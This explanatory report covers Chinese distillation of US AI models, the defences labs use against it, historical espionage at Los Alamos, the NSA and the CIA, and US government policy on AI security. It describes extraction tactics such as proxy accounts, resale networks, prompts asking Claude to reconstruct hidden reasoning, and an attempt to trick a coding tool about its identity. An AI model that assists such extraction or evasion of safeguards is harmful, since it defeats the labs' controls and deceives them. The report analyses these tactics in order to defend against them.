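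How much a theft matters therefore depends on how much time it saves the thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. A thief who gets all that progress *m* months early can do 2^(*m*/8) times as much with the same chips. A two-month head start is equivalent to having about 19 percent more chips, and a two-year head start is equivalent to having eight times as many. These figures are upper limits for a theft from one lab, because the estimate covers progress across the whole field, including published work.

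Some kinds of know-how also spread poorly through papers and job moves. A paper may explain an idea but omit the thousands of engineering decisions that make it work on a large cluster, and researchers seldom publish their failures. An engineer who changes jobs can remember the main idea but not 14,000 pages of specifications. The doubters' argument is stronger for compact ideas and features that outsiders can see in a product than for the sort of material Ding took.

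A rival still needs chips to use stolen methods. But Ding's files could have weakened the chip controls, because the TPU designs might help a Chinese company make its own AI chips. The company would still need an advanced factory and restricted chipmaking equipment.

When a researcher takes a method from one American lab to another, the United States still has it, but a foreign intelligence service can now steal it from whichever lab has weaker security.

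## Chinese distillation of U.S. models

Linwei Ding needed access to Google's internal documents, but a company can do much of the work of copying a model's abilities by distillation as a customer. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The U.S. and Chinese governments disagree about Chinese companies that distil American models without permission, often through accounts that hide the user's identity.

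### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. The student can already read and write because it has been trained on trillions of words of text in an earlier and far more expensive stage. The developer picks a skill to improve, such as fixing bugs, and prepares thousands of prompts that call for it. Software sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the replies. The developer then throws out poor replies, which is fairly easy for code because a computer can run it and check the result.

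The student learns to predict the saved replies one token at a time. If it gives probability *p* to the token the teacher wrote, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is 2.3 for a probability of 10 percent and about 0.1 for 90 percent. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the total penalty, and the student gradually comes to answer new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

A student model learns more from a teacher model's replies if they include the teacher's reasoning. Models that are good at hard problems write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A student trained only on final answers gets no examples of how to reach them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, considers copying chains of thought one of the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation.

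A teacher model can also grade the student model's work. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria. Such grades can be used for reinforcement learning, in which the student tries many answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A student trained this way doesn't have to imitate the teacher's wording, and it could become better than the teacher at some tasks.

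Some distillation projects are small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes one that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is appealing because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can keep reusing it.

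Distillation doesn't require a break-in, because the lab sells its model's answers. A competitor could copy the model's abilities even if the lab guarded the weights perfectly.

Distilling a model yields less than stealing its weights. A thief gets all of the model's capabilities, including those nobody has tested yet. A distiller gets mainly the skills its prompts covered, and only to the extent that the student model is large enough to learn them. Distillation works well for narrow skills with easily checked answers, such as programming, but poorly for broad knowledge, because no practical number of prompts would draw out everything the original model has learned. A thief has to train the lab's safeguards out of a stolen model, but a student model may never acquire them, because a distiller has little reason to collect the original model's refusals.

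### What the companies reported

Accusations against DeepSeek became prominent after January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The labs gave far more detail in February 2026.

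On 12 February OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work and reported new, disguised methods of evading OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). According to extracts in The News, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written software to collect outputs automatically and had reached the models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests. Google described similar attempts against Gemini the same month.

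On 23 February, Anthropic publicly attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. According to The Standard, in a letter to senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that, according to Anthropic, all four companies' campaigns targeted "agentic" skills, which let a model carry out long tasks by itself.

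| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | General and agentic reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

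Anthropic said it had high confidence in its February attributions. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while the company was still training its own model. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but the timing of MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans.

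Anthropic hasn't published the records behind these attributions, so outsiders can't check them. It also has a commercial interest in portraying its competitors as imitators. OpenAI's separate complaint makes the general accusation more credible but can't confirm Anthropic's counts.

DeepSeek is the company people most associate with distillation, but it accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February. It may have taken much more from OpenAI.

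The number of accounts is a poor guide to the scale of distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so many people there use "transfer stations", middlemen who forward questions to American models and hide their origin. According to Lawfare, their customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. ChinaTalk found access to Anthropic's models on sale for as little as 10 percent of the official price. It argues that American reports mistake this large grey market for something a few labs built. Anthropic's own findings partly support this criticism, since one network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated requests.

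Tom's Hardware reported that the resellers also keep their customers' questions and the answers they receive, and sell both as training data. A Chinese lab could therefore train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a prompt.

### The government's accusations

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. He alleged that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate President Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing.

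Kratsios also conceded that the copies fall short of the originals. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the memo describes products that perform comparably on selected benchmarks at lower cost. The memo commits the government to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

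The fullest official account came on 8 September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

The agencies alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also alleged that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool for its own software work and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained by distillation.

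The agencies described companies that spread their requests over several routes, including cloud providers, resellers and transfer stations, and switched automatically when a lab blocked one. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also checked the quality of the answers in case a lab had tampered with them.

The advisory gives conclusions but little of the intelligence behind them, and some of its details don't fit together. The agencies listed models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5, released that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. DeepSeek did issue later versions of both its models, which may be what the agencies meant. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These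 problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat every line as established.

The agencies' only statement about Beijing's role was that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* distinguishes awareness from direction. The agencies haven't accused Beijing of ordering the campaigns, so distillation looks more like commercial copying that a government tolerates than an intelligence operation.

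### China's answer

The Chinese embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September, its spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

In private talks in Chengdu in July, U.S. Commerce Department officials warned that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting in cases that did amount to theft but promised nothing concrete, according to a U.S. official cited by AsiaOne. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, although the government documents that Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models.

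The Americans accept much of the Chinese defence of distillation. Fudan University, in its reading of the White House memo, notes that Kratsios called legitimate distillation an essential part of the AI industry. Prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). But those developers were using weights that Chinese companies had published for others to use, whereas Anthropic had banned Chinese customers and companies used false accounts to get around the ban. The Chinese defence answers the charge that distillation is improper in itself but does not address this deception.

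### How much of China's progress it explains

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. People who have better information than the public disagree about how much distillation helped keep the gap that small.

A U.S. official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. The three agencies called it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Anthropic claimed only that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

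Nobody on either side has published a percentage for how much distillation contributes to the Chinese models' performance, or a method for calculating one. The obvious test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American models' outputs, and compare. Only the Chinese labs could do this for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the results. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* accepts that the campaigns' scale and persistence show that the labs value distillation, but concludes that the public record doesn't yet show how central it is to any one lab.

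The steady gap doesn't settle the question either. A company that copied released models would always trail them by a few months, but so would one that read American papers, tried American products and then did its own engineering. Distillation can also be indirect. If one Chinese lab distils Claude and publishes the resulting model's weights, another can build on that model without using Claude.

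Distillation probably matters most for coding and agentic work, the focus of most of the traffic that Anthropic described. The published evidence doesn't establish that distillation is the main reason for Chinese labs' progress. Distilled answers can't replace the long first stage of training, and a lab still needs capable engineers to build a good student model. Chinese labs have also had other help. A senior U.S. official said in February that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave Chinese developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

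Critics who say chip export controls have failed usually cite rapid Chinese progress as evidence. Anthropic argues that they misread this evidence because the progress came partly from distilling American models, and that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because doing it at scale requires advanced chips.

Rough arithmetic supports only part of that argument. If Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, a figure assumed here for illustration, they would total about 58 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training as 6 × parameters × tokens, or about 2.5 × 10²² for a model with 72 billion parameters. An H200 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed would need about 730 days, so 730 of them could finish in a day. Even strict export controls would be unlikely to keep that many chips from a company of Alibaba's size.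 The American lab's own chips do the computing needed to generate the answers.

But the student model must first be trained. If it was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, that stage took about 260 times as much computing as the distillation. Reinforcement learning in which the teacher grades the student's answers also takes more computing than simple imitation. Chip controls can therefore slow the training of a good student model, but they do little to stop a company that already has one from copying U.S. models' skills into it.

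### The labs' defences

Labs start by checking who their customers are and refusing those in banned countries. Lawfare describes middlemen who produce false identity documents and, when those fail, recruit real people in poor countries to pass the checks in person. Anthropic has tightened checks on the education, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters exploited most. Stricter checks make accounts more expensive to obtain fraudulently, but they also put off honest customers.

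Rate limits cap each account's use, so a distiller can get around them by opening more accounts. The Alibaba campaign spread 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days and 25,000 accounts, an average of about 26 per account per day, which is normal for a programmer. Some accounts must have been much busier, but a limit low enough to stop the average one would have made Claude useless to many paying customers.

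Looking for groups of accounts that act together works better than examining prompts one at a time. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself but has a clear purpose when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing exposed DeepSeek's accounts. The three agencies advise companies to also look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use. Distillers respond by mixing their prompts with other people's and replacing banned accounts within hours.

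Detection can also flag more honest customers than distillers, because distillers are rare. For example, a hypothetical service could have 50 million honest accounts and 25,000 run by distillers. A detector that caught 95 percent of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the honest ones would flag 23,750 and 50,000 accounts respectively, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be honest.

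This matters for another of the agencies' recommendations, that a lab subtly alter its answers when it suspects distillation, to make them less useful for training. Altered answers can damage the student model before the distiller notices. But The Next Web points out that customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers with no way of knowing. A customer who is wrongly blocked can at least complain. The agencies acknowledge that distillers can also test for tampering by asking questions whose answers they already know.

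Labs can give a student model less to learn from by withholding the chain of thought and showing customers only a summary or the final answer. Anthropic saw DeepSeek try to get around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. The written reasoning may differ from the model's actual reasoning and still be good training material. Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

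Hiding the reasoning also depends on the lab's software handling it correctly. In October 2026 the security firm Xint reported a flaw in how OpenAI's systems performed compaction, the shortening of a long conversation so the model can continue it. According to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), the flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could have made it cheaper to distil a rival system. A lab has to keep the reasoning available to its own model during a long task while hiding it from the customer, and one mistake can expose it.

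A distiller can spread a campaign across several labs and cloud providers so that no single lab sees all of it. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, and the White House memo promised federal help, so distillation is also a task for the government's partnerships with labs. But competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other, and Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty over the law was limiting the exchange of information. Just Security argues that sharing narrow security data would probably be lawful, and that the government should say so explicitly, as it did for cybersecurity information in 2014. Such a statement would be an easy improvement, since one lab's list of suspicious accounts could save another from having to find them itself.

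All of these defences apply only to the lab's own customers. They can't stop a company from buying other people's saved conversations with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as harder to stop than direct attacks. A lab can prevent distillation of a model completely only by giving no one outside the lab access to it.

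### Theft or breach of contract

Distillation is legal in itself, but it can break a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms bar them from training competing systems without permission. A lab can close the account or sue, but the account holder may be a reseller or a fake identity. A company that bought the outputs from someone else may never have agreed to the terms.

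Trade-secret law carries much heavier penalties but fits distillation less well than it fit Ding's case. Ding copied documents that Google kept inside the company. A lab sends its model's answers to anyone who pays, which makes it hard to argue that they are secret. Federal law also allows a company to reverse-engineer a product it obtained lawfully. Copyright offers little help because U.S. law doesn't protect text written entirely by a machine.

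The labs have two arguments in reply. First, trade-secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, which could cover the use of false accounts. Second, a lab that hides its model's reasoning has taken a reasonable measure to keep it secret, even if the lab sells the answers. A company that used false accounts to extract hidden reasoning would therefore be easier to accuse of theft than one that saved ordinary answers. Courts have not settled the matter, and Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether extracted outputs can be trade secrets at all.

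Prosecutors might do better with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, because distillers used false credentials to get past the labs' restrictions. But the people who run these campaigns are mostly in China, beyond the reach of American courts, unlike Ding, who was in California when the FBI arrested him.

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress in 2025 to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in violation of its terms of service. Such a law would fill the gap, but it would also let a private company decide what counts as a crime by rewriting its terms. American labs would be awkward advocates for it, since they trained their models on material scraped from the internet, often without permission.

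### Sanctions

The government can punish a company without proving theft. The Bureau of Industry and Security can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence to supply it, if there is "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is acting against U.S. national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security argues that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meet this standard. It proposes listing them first, then restricting their access to American cloud services, then freezing their assets if they continue. It reasons that losing access to chips or banks would hurt a distiller much more than account bans, which have almost no effect.

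Existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation itself (Osmonbekov, 2026). In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to identify companies that distil American models on a large scale and the networks that supply their accounts. The government would publish their names and consider them for the Entity List, and the president could freeze their property. The bill would also require an assessment of how much each company relies on distillation, which might finally produce a useful estimate.

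Chinese technology companies have evaded sanctions by creating new subsidiaries within weeks of a listing and operating through them. Sanctioning a few labs also does not stop others from building on their published weights. Freezing a lab's assets could harm American companies whose products use its open models, and Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. Martindale reported in September that China had warned of countermeasures. Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the White House's plan would frighten the Chinese labs.

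The U.S. government's treatment of Alibaba gives Chinese companies some reason not to worry about being penalized for distillation. Three agencies say Alibaba was distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025. Yet by May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved large sales of advanced chips to the company.

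## Spies inside Los Alamos, the NSA and the CIA

People who doubt that AI labs can protect their models from China can point out that the U.S. government has failed to protect its own secrets. During the Second World War, Soviet spies took the design of the atomic bomb from Los Alamos. In the 2010s someone obtained the NSA's hacking tools, and a CIA programmer stole the CIA's. The Los Alamos theft is stronger evidence than the CIA theft because it happened despite very strict security, while security was poor in the part of the CIA that lost its tools.

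### How Los Alamos guarded the bomb

Scientists in the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb, designed the weapon at Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, a fence nine and a half feet high, with barbed wire, alarms and 159 floodlights, surrounded the technical area, and a second surrounded the whole community. Everyone on the project needed a security clearance. From December 1943 censors read all personal mail, and the security office listened to some long-distance calls. Residents could leave the area only in emergencies until autumn 1944. Even then they could not visit Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and army security men watched the nearby towns.

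General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what their own job required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, thought the scientists had to talk to each other to solve the problem. He let anyone read a document if it would help them work better, and the scientists met at a weekly colloquium. Groves complained about how much they discussed there, and the two men compromised by keeping technicians out. AI labs face the same choice when they consider limiting each researcher to the information their own work requires.

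Security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 suspected cases of espionage across the Manhattan Project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). They had some success at Berkeley, where they learned that Soviet agents were approaching physicists. They put the physicists under surveillance and had some drafted into the army, which could post them away from sensitive work. In 1944 officials wrongly claimed in the project's internal history that they had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out, according to Aftergood's *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014). The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015) that Groves's officers caught no spies at Los Alamos.

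### The four known spies

The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* describes three people who spied from inside Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) adds a fourth, Oscar Seborer.

| Spy | Work at Los Alamos | What he could give away | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist in the British team | Detailed design of the plutonium bomb | Confessed in January 1950, eight years after he began spying |
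| Theodore Hall | The youngest scientist there | Data that confirmed and added to Fuchs's | The FBI learned of him in the early 1950s, the public in the mid-1990s |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Parts of the work on the bomb's explosive mechanism | Confessed in 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army electrical technician | Probably the circuit that fired the detonators | The FBI learned of him in 1955, and historians confirmed it in 2019 |

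All four spies at Los Alamos were authorized to work there. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were there at the same time, and none knew that the others were spying. Most of the Manhattan Project's spies were unpaid and volunteered out of sympathy with communism. Three of the four at Los Alamos were American-born, so screening by nationality would have missed them.

Dividing knowledge among staff limited the damage. The two technicians saw much less of the project than the two scientists, and the laboratory judges that Fuchs's information was almost certainly the most useful.

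Codebreakers identified spies whom the laboratory's guards had missed. In the late 1940s, in an effort called Venona, they read some of the Soviet intelligence service's wartime messages, which exposed Fuchs. His confession led the FBI to his courier and then to Greenglass. Venona also pointed to Hall, but he admitted nothing and the government would not reveal the codebreaking in court, so he went free. An AI lab cannot intercept a foreign service's messages, however good its own security is.

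Investigators never identified some of the Manhattan Project's other spies. In 1944, a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and even Soviet intelligence could not find out who had left it.

The Department of Energy thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept Soviet spies out, because so many Americans sympathised with communism. China has no comparable following among American engineers, so that reason applies less to it. But Chinese companies can offer money, which seems to have been enough for Linwei Ding.

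### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The Department of Energy estimates that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist who worked on the bomb, said the spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. If these figures are right, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly, which lasted about four years, by six months to two years.

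Estimates of the time saved are rough, and Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure it, because Soviet scientists also redid all the work themselves. They did so partly because they could not be sure the stolen information was genuine. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, suspected that an early British report on the bomb was a trap, and nobody in Moscow acted on it at first.

In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian describes what the spies contributed to the Soviet bomb. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to experiment on, so they did not know that it undergoes fission spontaneously. Spontaneous fission would have ruined the simplest type of bomb, which fires one piece of material into another. Fuchs told them about the problem and described the American solution, which uses explosives to compress a plutonium core. The Soviets copied the design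 because Stalin wanted a bomb quickly.

The Soviets still had to make the plutonium. In 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would find enough uranium. It had to shut down its first production reactor for a year because of technical problems, and the planned test date slipped from 1947 to 1949. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for or mining uranium.

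Groves also tried to deny the Soviet Union uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium supplies, but the following year Soviet prospectors found large deposits in eastern Germany. The shortage had been an obstacle until then. The head of the Soviet project estimated that finding 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Denial and secrecy both slowed the Soviet programme but did not stop it.

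Stolen research can also mislead a thief. Fuchs passed on early American hydrogen bomb ideas that turned out not to work. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Soviet scientists tried to build a weapon from them until early 1954. A company that steals a lab's research plans may copy the lab's mistakes too.

### The NSA's hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of hacking tools that belonged to the NSA's hacking unit and published some as a free sample. The group released more over the following months, including three complete tool kits for getting past firewalls and breaking into Windows and Linux computers, according to *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a 2017 New York Times report in the Star-Advertiser.

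Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools. Investigators first suspected that an NSA operative had carelessly left them on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them, according to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016). But the later releases included presentations and other files that no operative would have needed for hacking, so carelessness probably can't explain the whole loss. The intact tool kits suggested that an insider had walked out with a thumb drive. Harold Martin, a contractor who had hoarded classified files at home for many years, had much of the same material. Officials did not believe he had deliberately given it to the group, and a judge sentenced him to nine years for keeping it.

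The security expert Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, reasoned that only Russia or China was both able to hack the NSA and willing to publish the results. This is plausible but far from proof. According to the New York Times report, in November 2017 Russia was also the prime suspect in the CIA's loss. The CIA had already concluded internally that an employee was responsible.

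Hackers from North Korea to Russia used the published tools in attacks that forced hospitals in Pennsylvania, Britain and Indonesia to turn patients away. An attack on a European subsidiary cost FedEx $300 million. The stolen files all dated from 2013 or earlier, so the tools were at least three years old, but some still worked on computers whose owners had not fixed the flaws they exploited.

The search for a culprit hurt the NSA too. Hundreds of people had access to the leaked code. The agency gave employees lie-detector tests and suspended some of them. Experienced hackers left for better-paid private jobs. Staff had to replace much of the arsenal, which reduced the number of new operations.

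### The CIA's own verdict on Vault 7

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. The range is wide because the network that held the tools kept too few records of what its users did.

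The task force called day-to-day security "woefully lax". Users shared administrators' passwords and could view old data indefinitely. The CIA had not compartmentalized most of its sensitive cyberweapons and had no effective controls on removable drives. Managers had failed to act together on warning signs about staff. Yet the network was officially accredited and met every CIA requirement in force at the time. An AI lab could likewise pass an audit and still have serious weaknesses if the audit's requirements are out of date.

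The tools were on a specialised network, separate from the CIA's main one. The CIA monitored its main network well but had been slow to extend the same monitoring to separate ones, partly because staff resisted it. Isolating the network therefore did little to protect the tools from someone who already worked there.

The CIA didn't notice the theft for about a year, until WikiLeaks announced it. The CIA's task force wrote that if the thief had secretly given the data to a foreign state, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Because the CIA was admitting its own failure, this is some of the best evidence that a theft from an AI lab could go unnoticed if the thief doesn't publicize it.

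The network's "Gold folder" held the finished versions of the tools and their source code. The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never got it, partly because the folder was better protected and partly because its several terabytes were harder to export. That is encouraging for labs that rely on the large size of model weights to slow a thief, though size alone would not have protected the folder if the thief really took as much as 34 terabytes.

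A jury convicted the programmer, Joshua Schulte, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, mostly for the leak. The judge said that probably nobody would ever know the full extent of the damage, according to Fortune (2024). Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* quotes a Washington Post report that the CIA had to shut down some operations.

Vault 7 is weak evidence that strong protection fails, because the network lacked even the tight access limits and insider monitoring of RAND's SL3. The case is better evidence that skilled people neglect security when they are in a hurry. The task force blamed a culture that put creativity and collaboration first, and a frontier lab racing its competitors might have a similar culture.

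### How frontier labs compare

Hundreds of people could have leaked the NSA's tools, and four known spies were enough to leak atomic bomb secrets from Los Alamos. An AI lab can keep most researchers away from its model weights, but they need its algorithmic secrets to do their work, just as Klaus Fuchs needed bomb secrets to do his.

Soviet intelligence needed someone inside Los Alamos, but hackers anywhere in the world can attack a lab that sells its model online. A lab that disconnected its most valuable models from the internet would still have to watch its staff, since a CIA employee stole the Vault 7 hacking tools from an isolated network.

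Scientists at Los Alamos needed permission to visit another American laboratory, but Ding spent five months in China while working for Google. Travel rules might have exposed Ding sooner, but they did not stop Fuchs, who could pass documents to a courier without leaving the country.

The Soviet Union needed years and a huge new industry to turn stolen designs into a bomb, and the theft saved it only a year or two. Algorithmic secrets are closer to the bomb design, because a thief still has to train a model. Stolen weights are more like the NSA's tools, which were ready to use, so the short time saved in the atomic case is no reassurance about the theft of finished models.

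The plutonium bomb was still worth copying after four years, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months. Delaying a theft by a few months therefore helps an AI lab more than it would have helped Los Alamos. Six more months of secrecy would have lengthened the American atomic monopoly by about an eighth. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, so a thief who got an American model six months late would gain only about a month over waiting for a Chinese equivalent. If chip controls widened the gap to two years, the same theft would gain 18 months. The more chip controls widen the gap, the more a stolen model is worth and the more protection a lab needs.

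### What a list of failures leaves out

Los Alamos, the Shadow Brokers and Vault 7 are famous because secrecy failed. Nobody can make a full list of the secrets that governments kept, so these cases can't show how often protection works. Neither Germany nor Japan got a spy into the Manhattan Project, which was an important success. The Allies secretly recorded captured German physicists as they heard about Hiroshima, and Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, at first doubted that the bomb was atomic.

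The record also omits thefts that nobody discovered. The public learned of the NSA and CIA losses because someone published the files, and did not learn about Seborer for more than 70 years. An analyst who counts only known cases could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Secrecy can also draw attention to what it hides. In 1942 Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing work on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. An AI lab that suddenly stops publishing on a promising subject could give a rival the same kind of hint.

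The value of delaying a rival depends on what happens during the delay. *Catching Fuchs* calls the time Fuchs saved the Soviets insignificant beside a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades. According to Wellerstein, Groves would have said that secrecy was meant to raise a rival's costs and gain time, and was never expected to last forever. Even a year can matter a great deal in a crisis. A one-year delay would have moved the first Soviet test from before the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 to after it, though nobody knows whether that would have changed Stalin's decisions.

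## Government help for AI companies since June 2026

AI labs depend on the government for the kind of codebreaking that exposed Klaus Fuchs. The government's stated policy is to help willing labs protect themselves. President Trump set this policy on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the memorandum concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use AI, but one paragraph, section 4(c), concerns protecting the companies that build AI.

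### What Trump ordered

Section 4(c) gave four officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The officials are the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense), the secretary of energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA, who must act through its AI Security Center.

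Threat intelligence is the hardest kind of help for a lab to get elsewhere. If the NSA learns that a foreign hacking group is about to use a particular server, it can give the server's address to a lab, which can then block it and search its logs for earlier visits. But the warning may reveal how the NSA found out, so the agency has to remove the revealing details or deal only with lab employees who hold security clearances.

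The agencies may also run joint "AI red-team exercises", in which friendly experts play the attacker. This could mean government hackers trying to steal a lab's weights, as Nevo proposed, or testing what a model will do for a malicious user. Only the first tests a lab's defences against theft. The rest of the list covers help with vetting staff, security research that companies can't do alone, stronger physical and computer security at data centres, and the kind of technical support that defence contractors get.

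The agencies have a lot of freedom because the partnerships "may include" these kinds of help but don't have to. A single agreement to give one lab occasional briefings would arguably meet the deadline. The memorandum provides no money and gives the FBI no task in section 4(c), although the FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States and arrested Linwei Ding.

No single agency is in charge. The four officials only have to coordinate "when practicable". An earlier opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, had called for one lead agency, modelled on the Energy Department's role in protecting electricity companies. With a lead agency, a lab that finds an intruder would know whom to call.

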